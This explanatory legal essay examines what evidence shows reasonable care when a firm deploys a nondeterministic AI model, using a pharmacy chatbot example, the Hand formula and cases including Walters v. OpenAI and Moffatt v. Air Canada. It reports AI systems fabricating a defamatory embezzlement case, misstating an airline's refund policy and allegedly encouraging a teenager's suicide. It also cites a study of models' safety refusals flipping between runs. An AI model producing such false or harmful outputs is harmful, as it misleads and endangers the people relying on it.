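# What evidence could show reasonable care when deploying a nondeterministic model

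## Reasonable care and models whose outputs vary

Negligence is the part of tort law that makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which means the precautions that a reasonable person or firm would take against foreseeable harm in the same circumstances. They do not have to show that the defendant meant any harm.

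A nondeterministic model is an AI model that can give different outputs for the same input under the same nominal settings. Nearly all the large language models that the public uses are nondeterministic. A firm that releases one can expect it to fail sometimes, and cannot list in advance everything it might output. If an output harms someone, the dispute will depend largely on what the firm did before and after release, and on what records it kept of that work.

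Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines, such as how much to take, what to do about a missed dose, and whether two drugs are safe together. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month. The chain is the deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use in a product or service), and it licenses the underlying language model from a technology company, the developer (the organisation that builds or trains the model). One firm can be both. A failure is an output that breaches a criterion the chain wrote down before testing. A serious failure might be a tenfold dosing error.

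### Duty, breach, causation and damage

In the United States, negligence is mostly state common law, so the details vary by state. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the usual elements as duty, breach, causation and injury, and says the plaintiff must prove that each is more likely true than not.

Duty is usually easy to establish, because most courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. Damage normally means bodily harm or damage to property, and courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone. For causation, the patient must show that she would have escaped the injury had the chain taken proper care, and the link between the carelessness and the injury must not be too remote. Breach is the failure to take reasonable care, and a jury usually decides whether it occurred.

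Test and monitoring records bear mostly on breach. They can matter to causation too. If the test that the chain skipped would never have caught the error, skipping it did not cause the injury. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, also finds that AI puts most of its strain on the breach element of negligence law, since doctors, drivers and financial advisers already owe duties of care and AI changes how they make their decisions.

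The standard is objective. On Choi's account, a court would expect every AI modeler, hobbyist or expert, to know what a reasonably prudent modeler knows, so ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse. Matching the rest of the industry would not be enough if the industry lags behind. But modelers would not have to use cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet adopted.

### Conduct, foresight and luck

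*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Their damages differ enormously, but they are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

When a model's outputs vary, a single output cannot by itself prove negligence or reasonable care. Suppose two pharmacy chains buy the same model, test it in the same way and release it on the same day. A patient at one chain receives a dangerous answer, while the same question at the other happens to produce a safe one. The chains took the same care even though the answers differed. Courts look at what the defendant knew or should have known at the time and try to keep hindsight out, so the date on a test report can matter as much as its contents.

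A good average doesn't prove reasonable care either. Selbst imagines a hospital where doctors misdiagnose 10% of cancer screenings and an AI tool reduces the figure to 5%. Because machines and people make different mistakes, the patients misdiagnosed with the tool would probably be almost entirely different from those the doctors would have misdiagnosed, and the overall improvement would not answer their individual complaints. The pharmacy could likewise outperform its own call centre on average and still be careless, for instance if staff had reported wrong children's doses for three months and nobody had acted.

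Most US courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable at the breach stage. A developer will probably still argue that nobody could have predicted the particular answer. Some scholars think this argument has force, because if the people who built the system could not anticipate its behaviour, it is hard to see how a reasonable person could. Abungu and Choi both reply that the general kind of harm is what matters. A wrong dose, for example, is one of the most obvious risks of a medication assistant.

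Abungu goes further, arguing that opacity is a design choice because developers chose architectures that are more accurate but less interpretable. Abungu concludes that courts should relax foreseeability at the duty stage when autonomous agents injure people. This is a proposal for reform, not a description of current law. One weakness in the argument is that the more transparent alternatives Abungu names, such as decision trees and rule-based systems, could not hold an open-ended conversation about medicines. The real choice was whether to use an opaque model for this job at all. The dispute matters little for the pharmacy because the category of harm is so obvious. The remaining questions are how likely the harm was and what the chain could have done about it.

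### The Hand formula

The best-known way of putting that argument in order comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker whose propeller holed her, and went down with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution when

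B < P × L

Hand remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and the court held only that the company should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight.

*The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, from Lewis & Clark Law School, explains that using the formula means naming a specific precaution the defendant did not take and weighing its burden. For the pharmacy, P comes from the failure rate, which is the probability that one use, drawn from the expected mix of uses, ends in a failure. Suppose serious failures occur in 0.02% of conversations, or one in 5,000, which makes ten a month. If each causes an average loss of $5,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a month. A pharmacist review that costs $20,000 a month and halves the failures would prevent $25,000 of that loss, so the chain should buy it.

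The review's $20,000 cost should be compared with the $25,000 in losses it would prevent, not the whole $50,000. A second review at the same price that halved the remaining five failures would save only $12,500, so the formula would not require it. The first review breaks even at eight failures a month, a rate of 0.016%. The chain's legal position could therefore depend on whether its assistant fails ten times in 50,000 conversations or seven, which the chain can learn only by testing and monitoring. Testing is also a precaution with a cost, so a chain that honestly estimated four failures a month has a defence only if better testing at a sensible price would not have revealed ten.

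Actual cases are rarely this simple. According to Justia's commentary on the case, people can value each of the three variables in many ways. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law reprinted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, treats likelihood, severity and burden as "primary factors" to weigh, rather than multiplying them as Hand did.

Perry (2024) points out that courts applying the formula almost never count the harm a precaution does to other people. For example, a news site that withholds unconfirmed details about an alleged swindler protects a possibly innocent person but may leave future victims unwarned. Similarly, a review that holds the pharmacy's answers until morning could leave a patient without advice about a double dose at midnight.

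Averages also hide how losses are distributed. Ten failures with a mean loss of $5,000 might be nine that cost $500 each and one that cost $45,500. A review that caught five of the $500 failures would halve the number of failures, as promised, but prevent only $2,500 of the $50,000 loss. A dollar total also doesn't show who was harmed. If most failures affected patients who write in Spanish, the total would be the same, but Selbst's analysis suggests a separate argument against the chain, that it should have known the tool was likely to harm those patients.

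### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws the next token at random from that distribution. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours the highest-scoring token. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 3 and 1, the first would have a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.5. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

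Small differences in sampling can have large effects when the model also operates tools. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer support agent that receives the same message twice. It checks the account in one run and recommends escalation to a human in the other. The pharmacy's assistant might look up the patient's other prescriptions in one run and answer without checking them in the next.

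A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reported that a large open model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different completions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

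The outputs vary because computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. To save time, servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. This changes the final digits of the tokens' scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them, and everything after the swap can differ. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same traffic, but no user controls the traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) likewise identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, but the same mechanism can also swap tokens when the difference matters.

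Later measurements show that this is common and that a test can easily miss it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the outputs of small models running one request at a time with their outputs in batches of 32. On a set of maths problems, 53.8% of the generated sequences differed somewhere. For one model, inputs of 512 tokens showed no numerical disturbance at any batch size tested, but at 384 tokens more than half of the steps showed some disturbance in batches of 8 or 16. An engineer who checked repeatability only at 512 tokens would have wrongly concluded that the system was deterministic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that going from two graphics processors to four generally made the model's token probabilities less stable. Such shifts also matter above temperature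 zero because, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains, they alter the probabilities from which the software samples.

When a model gets the same request more than once, its decision to refuse or comply can change, as well as its wording. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each, and recorded whether the model refused, partly complied or complied. Depending on the model, the decision changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5% to 12%. Some of this variation came from the grader (the person or model that decides whether a tested output is a failure), which did not always label the same text the same way. The models were small and the rates may not carry over to a commercial system, but they are a good reason to distrust a test that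 asks each question only once.

### What identical outputs would and would not fix

Engineers can now remove most of the numerical variation if they accept slower processing. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical completions out of 1,000 by using arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the deterministic code. LMSYS has built a similar mode into SGLang, its engine for serving models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact repeatability as a tractable engineering problem. A developer who tells a court that variation at temperature zero was unavoidable therefore has a weak argument.

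But a model can be repeatable without being safe. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but patients could still type far too many sensible questions to test them all. "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" and "is ibuprofen ok, I'm on lisinopril" are different inputs, and a correct answer to one doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the other. A deterministic assistant would also repeat a wrong answer to every patient who sent the same question in the same context.

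In Hand's terms, determinism is a precaution that imposes a real burden and, by itself, hardly lowers P, the probability of harm. It does make past errors easier to reproduce and study. But P still depends on how often the model errs across the questions patients actually ask, which a firm can only estimate from samples.

### What the developer and the deployer can each know

Even a perfectly repeatable model sits inside a system that changes. Pharmacists revise the leaflets that the assistant retrieves, a patient's record gains a new prescription, a stock database times out. The vendor may also replace the model behind an unchanged product name, without telling anyone. Hydari and Iqbal sort such sources of variation by layer, and for the pharmacy control over them divides roughly like this:

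| Source of variation | Developer (the vendor) | Deployer (the pharmacy chain) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and temperature | Sets defaults and limits | Chooses a setting where the vendor allows it |
| Batching, precision and hardware | Controls them on its own servers | Controls them only if it hosts the model itself |
| Model version | Decides when to change it and knows what changed | Can hold a version fixed if the vendor offers that, or look for changes by re-testing |
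| Instructions and retrieved documents | Usually sees little of them | Writes, selects and can freeze them |
| Tools and live data | Usually sees little of them | Decides what the assistant can reach, and can save what came back |
| Patients and their questions | Knows typical use across many customers | Knows its own patients |

According to Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024), most of a developer's discretion in building a model lies in choosing the learning algorithm, training settings and data, and even there developers often reuse other people's work. The pharmacy chain makes none of those decisions and could not inspect most of them. But it does know the operational profile, meaning the expected mix of users, inputs and conditions in real use. If half its patients are over 70 and take five or more drugs, the vendor's general test results may be a poor guide to how the model performs for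 them, and the chain is the party in a position to notice.

Selbst is pessimistic about holding AI users accountable. When a tool finds patterns no human can see, the doctor or adviser relying on it often can't tell an insight from a mistake, and no theory of negligence blames people for harm that greater care would not have prevented. That worry applies less to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist can check a dose against a reference book. The chain can't foresee which conversation will go wrong, but it can sample transcripts, restrict the assistant to certain drugs and route risky questions to staff.

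Responsibility can shift if the deployer alters the model. Choi thinks a developer's claim that the harm was unforeseeable is stronger when a third party has retrained the model and its behaviour differs substantially from the original. Conversely, if the vendor updates the model without notice, the chain is left relying on tests of a model it no longer runs. The chain may be unable to stop the update, but it can ask for a contract term requiring notice. Asking is a very small burden, so under Hand's formula a chain that never asked would have trouble justifying the omission.

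## What courts have treated as evidence for and against care

Very few disputes over AI have ended in a ruling on whether anyone took reasonable care. In two that did, the side that offered no evidence about precautions lost on that point. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025, and Air Canada lost *Moffatt v. Air Canada* before a Canadian tribunal in February 2024. Neither ruling binds many other courts and neither case involved a physical injury, so a pharmacy chain has reason to read both with caution.

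### Walters v. OpenAI

On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights news site, used ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the foundation's board. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and entered only a web link. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet. When Riehl entered the link again, it summarized an embezzlement case that did not exist. On the next attempt, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host Riehl had known for more than a decade.

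Riehl knew at once that something was wrong, confirmed it with the head of the foundation and published nothing. The next day, he and Walters each re-entered exactly the same prompts, and OpenAI stressed in its brief that the accusation did not recur. That is weak evidence with a nondeterministic model, because an error that occurs in one run in ten has an 81% chance of not appearing in two attempts.

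Walters sued for defamation. OpenAI argued early on that Riehl had not believed the output and that its terms of use warned of errors, but the court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Ballard Spahr, 2024). At that stage, a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. OpenAI later asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no important fact is in dispute. By then, lawyers had questioned Riehl and Walters under oath, and OpenAI had an expert report.

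The expert, Christopher Jules White, wrote that OpenAI had "gone to great lengths" to reduce hallucinations (a model's fluent false statements) by training on enormous amounts of data and then training further on human feedback. He added that nobody could predict and prevent every such error, and that checking facts while the model was writing was not technically feasible. OpenAI also showed that it had warned Riehl when he signed up, in its terms of use, and in a line directly below the box where he typed.

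Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not proved fault, and that Walters had conceded under oath that he suffered no harm.

Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Judge Cason's negligence analysis at length. Cason found that Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. Dori, in a summary for the law firm Covington, notes that the judge contrasted this with OpenAI's evidence that it led the industry in trying to avoid mistaken output. Walters had argued that releasing ChatGPT was itself negligent because OpenAI knew it would make things up. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, or liability regardless of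 care, and that no developer could then run a large language model without being liable for every error it made.

This seems right as a matter of ordinary negligence law. Every pharmacist knows that pharmacists sometimes misread prescriptions, but nobody thinks it careless to open a pharmacy. The holding is narrower than it may appear, though, because Walters relied only on the fact that errors would happen. A patient would be making a different argument, Hand's, if they could show how often an assistant gives dangerous doses, how badly those errors hurt people, and how cheaply the chain could have prevented them.

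In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By analogy, a developer could be negligent for releasing a model at all if its remaining risk was unreasonably large, even if no further precaution could have reduced it. The plaintiff would need evidence of how large the risk was.

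### How far Walters reaches

The passages Goldman quotes from the decision support the conclusion that Walters failed to prove OpenAI had not acted as a reasonable publisher. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) goes further and reads the decision as a finding that OpenAI had. Walters did not try to rebut OpenAI's expert. An expert for Walters might have pointed to a precaution OpenAI had skipped, such as stopping the model from summarising a link it had just said it could not open.

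The decision also comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. It concerns defamation, where negligence means a publisher's lack of care about whether what it publishes is true. As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He would have lost even if he had proved negligence.

Goldman also sees a problem with measuring OpenAI against industry practice, because OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the standard it has to meet, while smaller firms without its resources may struggle to match it. Courts would also have to decide which industry to use for comparison and whether the defendant should have adopted newer techniques that work better. A small deployer such as a regional pharmacy chain can't just reuse OpenAI's evidence. White described efforts to make ChatGPT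 more accurate in general, but the chain would have to show what it did to make doses accurate.

The warnings helped OpenAI mainly because they made it unreasonable for Riehl to believe the output, and that reasoning may not carry over to other cases either. Walters argued that people expect a research tool to give them facts, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. A retrospective on the media-law blog Inforrm suggests that disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI more. Disclaimers are an especially weak defense for a pharmacy, because it offers the assistant so that patients will act on the answers.

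### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The same message linked to a page that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the deadline, but the airline refused.

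In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated Moffatt's claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and said that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

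Rivers then found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. He reasoned briefly that the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. He did not mention testing, error rates or monitoring, and could not have assessed them, because Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

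Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless with its chatbot, but he did not say that it lost because it kept no test records. He did draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that a party withheld evidence because it would have hurt their case, but only about the price of the bereavement fare. The burden of proof formally stayed with Moffatt throughout, as it did with Walters. In practice, a wrong answer, a contradictory web page and silence from the airline were enough to meet it.

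Rivers decided this small claim on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. If it followed a fixed script, the airline could have found the error by reading the script once. A firm with a nondeterministic model has no such script to read, so its defence would have to rest on samples of the model's answers and on what the firm did with the results.

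### What the suits over suicides allege

The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. Its complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day. It also alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour). Ramakrishnan lists several later complaints over suicides or homicides that make similar allegations. One also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

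In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI denies that it was careless. It says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, that the model passed, and that a published scorecard shows this. It also says it kept testing and updating the model after release.

The allegations and the denial don't prove what happened inside the company, but they show which documents the two sides expect to matter. The allegation about a week of testing has force because it compares that week with OpenAI's own plan. A week isn't careless in itself, because it is plenty for some releases. Walters lost partly because he could not say what a reasonable firm would have done. A plaintiff who obtains a plan that the defendant wrote and then cut can at least begin to answer that question. A firm's internal plan does not set the legal standard, and the firm may have had a good reason to change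 it. The firm would do well to record that reason when it makes the change.

The scorecard is limited evidence of care if the tests didn't cover the kind of conversation that led to the harm. For example, if the pharmacy chain tested only single questions and a patient received a fatal answer after 40 messages, a good score would show some diligence but would not address the main complaint.

Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, had defended itself by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. White's report in *Walters* said that preventing every hallucination was nearly impossible, but OpenAI used that to explain why errors remained despite its efforts. A firm that pleaded impossibility alone would invite the jury to ask why it released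 the model.

Some of these disputes may involve product liability as well as negligence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that the company's chatbot is a product for this purpose. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it did not decide whether the company had been careful. The classification matters because some forms of product liability depend little on the defendant's conduct. One test for a defective design weighs its risks against its benefits, much as negligence does. Another is whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, and a thorough validation file would help the defendant less under that test.

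### The UK statement on AI harms

English courts have had few AI liability cases, so lawyers have tried to work out the answers in advance. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published its final statement on the subject in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out how existing law applies to unintended harm in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to consider it and find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

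For false statements by chatbots, the taskforce emphasizes records of conduct. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, it suggests that a court assessing negligence should look at careless acts that allowed the output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than at the output itself. In *Moffatt*, Rivers came close to judging the output instead of the conduct behind it. Under both approaches, a business is generally responsible for the chatbot on its own website.

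Whittaker, who was in the expert group behind the statement, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement treats developers differently according to what they build. The maker of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The maker of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that nobody tested enough. Professionals may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model, fail to validate its outputs, or refuse to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

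On this view, the pharmacy chain, which turned a general model into a medicines assistant, has more to prove than its vendor. Good evidence of care will not always protect a defendant. The final version of the statement adds that some duties are non-delegable, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya explains that anyone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if they were not negligent in allowing its use.

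### Letting the output prove the breach

Walters might have done better with an expert, but future plaintiffs could struggle to hire one to explain the evidence to a jury, even if they obtain every relevant document. Ramakrishnan observes that most experts on the leading models work at the companies that build them. Many independent testers used to work at those companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on their goodwill for access to the models.

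Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide or endorsing a psychotic user's plainly false beliefs, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of breach. Courts already allow something similar under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), where a jury may infer negligence from a type of accident that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. Many states have a similar doctrine for products that plainly malfunction.

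The proposal has two versions. In the weaker one, the malfunction satisfies the plaintiff's burden of production, the duty to offer enough evidence for a jury to consider, and the jury can decide either way. In the stronger one, the judge also shifts the burden of persuasion to the defendant, which loses unless it proves it was probably careful.

Courts would need to define "malfunction". Ramakrishnan suggests two possible tests. The first is whether the behaviour would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, and the second is whether it violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. A tenfold overdose recommended by a pharmacy's assistant would surely meet the second test, but an answer that left out a rare interaction between two drugs probably would not.

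Ramakrishnan concedes that this moves negligence somewhat towards strict liability. One drawback is that plaintiffs who can win without investigating have less reason to uncover and publicise how a company made its decisions, and that publicity is a deterrent. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit, and that plaintiffs will investigate anyway because proof of egregious conduct brings larger awards, as the allegations in *Raine* suggest.

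Cason's reasoning in *Walters* allows the milder version, at least in theory, because a careful firm could still win by showing that it took care. It is much harder to know whether juries would accept that evidence after hearing about a child's death.

How much a bad output really tells a jury depends on how often careful firms produce the same output. Suppose a share c of firms are careless, and that their assistants make a given error at rate r₁, while careful firms' assistants make it at rate r₂. If all the firms handle equally many conversations, the chance that a given error came from a careless firm is

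P(careless | error) = c·r₁ / (c·r₁ + (1 − c)·r₂)

Suppose half of all firms are careless, and their assistants make a tenfold dosing error once in 5,000 conversations. If careful firms' assistants make that error once in 50,000, there is a 91% chance that a given error came from a careless firm, and inferring negligence looks fair. If care only cuts the rate to one in 10,000, the chance is 67%. If, in addition, only one firm in ten is careless, the chance falls to 18%, and a jury that inferred carelessness from the output alone would usually be wrong.

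So the doctrine suits errors that good precautions nearly eliminate much better than errors that persist despite them, and nondeterministic models produce many errors of the second kind. Nobody has reliable figures for c, r₁ or r₂ in pharmacies. A defendant's own measurements would at least help the jury estimate how often its assistant made the error, and records of what the defendant did to reduce that rate would help show which group the defendant belonged to.

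### When a test record helps the other side

The same measurements can also be used as evidence against the firm that made them. Suppose that in March the pharmacy chain runs 10,000 simulated conversations and finds six tenfold errors in doses for small children. The product manager writes "known issue, fix next quarter" and the assistant stays online, and in April a child receives a dose with the same error.

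The test report would now help the parents at almost every step. It shows that the chain foresaw this kind of harm, and it estimates how likely the harm was, which is usually hard for an outsider to learn. If the chain could have sent all questions about children's doses to a pharmacist, the burden of doing so was small and the chain would have few arguments left. The report also helps with causation, since acting on it would probably have prevented the injury.

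A company's investigation of its own risks could also raise the damages it owes. Courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for reckless indifference to the rights of others. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that investigates its risks is building "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys", because its files may show both the harm its product can cause and that the company knew about it. Makers of toxic substances have had the same incentive not to investigate for decades.

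A firm should assume that the other side will see such files. In American civil cases, a process called discovery lets each side question the other's witnesses under oath and demand relevant documents, including emails, chat messages and draft reports. In *Walters*, discovery mostly hurt the plaintiff. OpenAI obtained text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" from the case, and he admitted under questioning by its lawyers that he had not been harmed. Courts can also punish a firm for deleting such files once it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

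A firm also cannot count on keeping the material confidential. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, sealed parts of the *Walters* record in November 2024. A law clinic at New York University asked it to lift the seal, and neither side objected. In its *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), the court found that no one had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest.

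Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). So companies that have a lawyer commission their tests, hoping to keep the results out of court, may still have to disclose what the tests found. The parents' lawyer may be unable to obtain the engineer's memo to the chain's lawyer, but can still ask the engineer under oath how many doses were wrong. A related rule shields documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. It generally does not cover tests that the chain would have run anyway to decide whether to release the assistant.

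Privilege has another drawback for a firm that wants to prove it was careful, because a party usually can't rely on the favourable part of a privileged investigation and withhold the rest. If the chain wants the jury to hear that it tested 10,000 conversations, it must expect the jury to hear about the six errors. It makes more sense to run release tests as ordinary engineering work that outsiders will one day read, and to ask lawyers separately for legal advice about the results.

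### Repairs after an injury

In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect, so that firms will not delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. If the chain blocks questions about children's doses the day after the child's injury, the parents cannot offer the block as proof that the chain was careless before.

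The rule has wide exceptions. The parents may use the repair as evidence for another purpose, such as showing that the precaution was feasible if the chain disputes that. Several federal appeals courts have also held that the rule covers the repair itself and not the investigation that led to it, so the engineers' report on what went wrong may still be admitted. States have their own versions of the rule, and the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that California's does not apply to strict product liability claims. This matters here because many of the chatbot suits are in California courts.

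The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit, and this limit causes more trouble for software than for most products. If the chain fixes the English version of its assistant in May and a patient using the Spanish version is hurt in June, the patient can use the May fix to show what the chain knew. A firm that updates its model every few weeks will accumulate many such fixes. After each one, it ought to check whether the same fault might occur elsewhere.

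Other countries may offer less protection. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee emailed Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Rivers recounted the email in his decision. His tribunal can accept any evidence it considers relevant, even if a court would not admit it.

### Whether it is safer not to look

Firms have some reason to limit testing. A firm that finds a serious fault and ignores it is probably in a worse position than one that never looked, because it has created proof that it knew about the fault and exposed itself to punitive damages.

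But under the objective standard that Choi describes, ignorance is a poor defence when the firm should have known. Ramakrishnan cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), a case outside AI in which New York's highest court let investors pursue an investment bank over an employee's fraud. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known of the risk from his past behaviour. A wrong dose is such an obvious risk with a medicines assistant that the chain gains almost nothing by failing to confirm it.

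A chain that skipped testing has its best argument on causation, because it could say that a test would have made no difference. If the assistant makes a certain error once in 5,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 would have missed it 82% of the time. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks this problem is serious enough to justify strict liability for AI developers. Ramakrishnan disagrees because courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. The patient could also reply that a reasonable test would have covered far more than 1,000 conversations.

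A firm that never tested also has no evidence of its care to show a jury. OpenAI had an expert who could describe its efforts, while Air Canada had no account of its chatbot. If courts adopted the stronger version of the malfunction doctrine, the untested firm would lose almost automatically whenever its model did something egregious. It would also keep injuring people through faults it could have fixed, and each of them could sue.

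The pharmacy chain should therefore reject the advice not to look for faults, but it should respond to any it finds. If it had responded to the six errors in March by sending children's doses to a pharmacist and running the test again, the same report would have been among its best evidence of reasonable care. It need not fix everything, since reasonable care allows some risk to remain after precautions, but somebody with authority should record why that risk was acceptable and what it would have cost to reduce it further.

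The advice is harder to dismiss for obscure risks that no reasonable firm would have been expected to look for. A developer that investigates such a risk may create the only evidence against itself, when it might never have faced a claim if it had not looked. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits to govern the most advanced models, because their developers are often the only ones who can discover what those models might do. One proposed remedy is to make a developer pay extra damages if it injures someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks before anyone is hurt, with independent parties empowered to check that they do.

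## How medical device validation handles outputs that cannot all be checked

A firm that makes sterile surgical kits cannot test the seal on every pouch, because the usual strength test pulls the seal apart and ruins the pouch. An untested weak seal may go unnoticed until a patient gets an infection. Medical device makers therefore have long experience in showing that a process is sound without checking every output. The pharmacy chain has much the same problem with its assistant's answers.

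Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, requires a manufacturer to validate any production process whose output "cannot be or is not verified" by later monitoring or measurement, and whose faults would therefore appear only in use. Validation means showing by objective evidence that the process consistently achieves the planned results. The manufacturer must document its methods and acceptance criteria (the limits that results must meet), explain its sample sizes where it uses statistics, and state what would require it to validate the process again.

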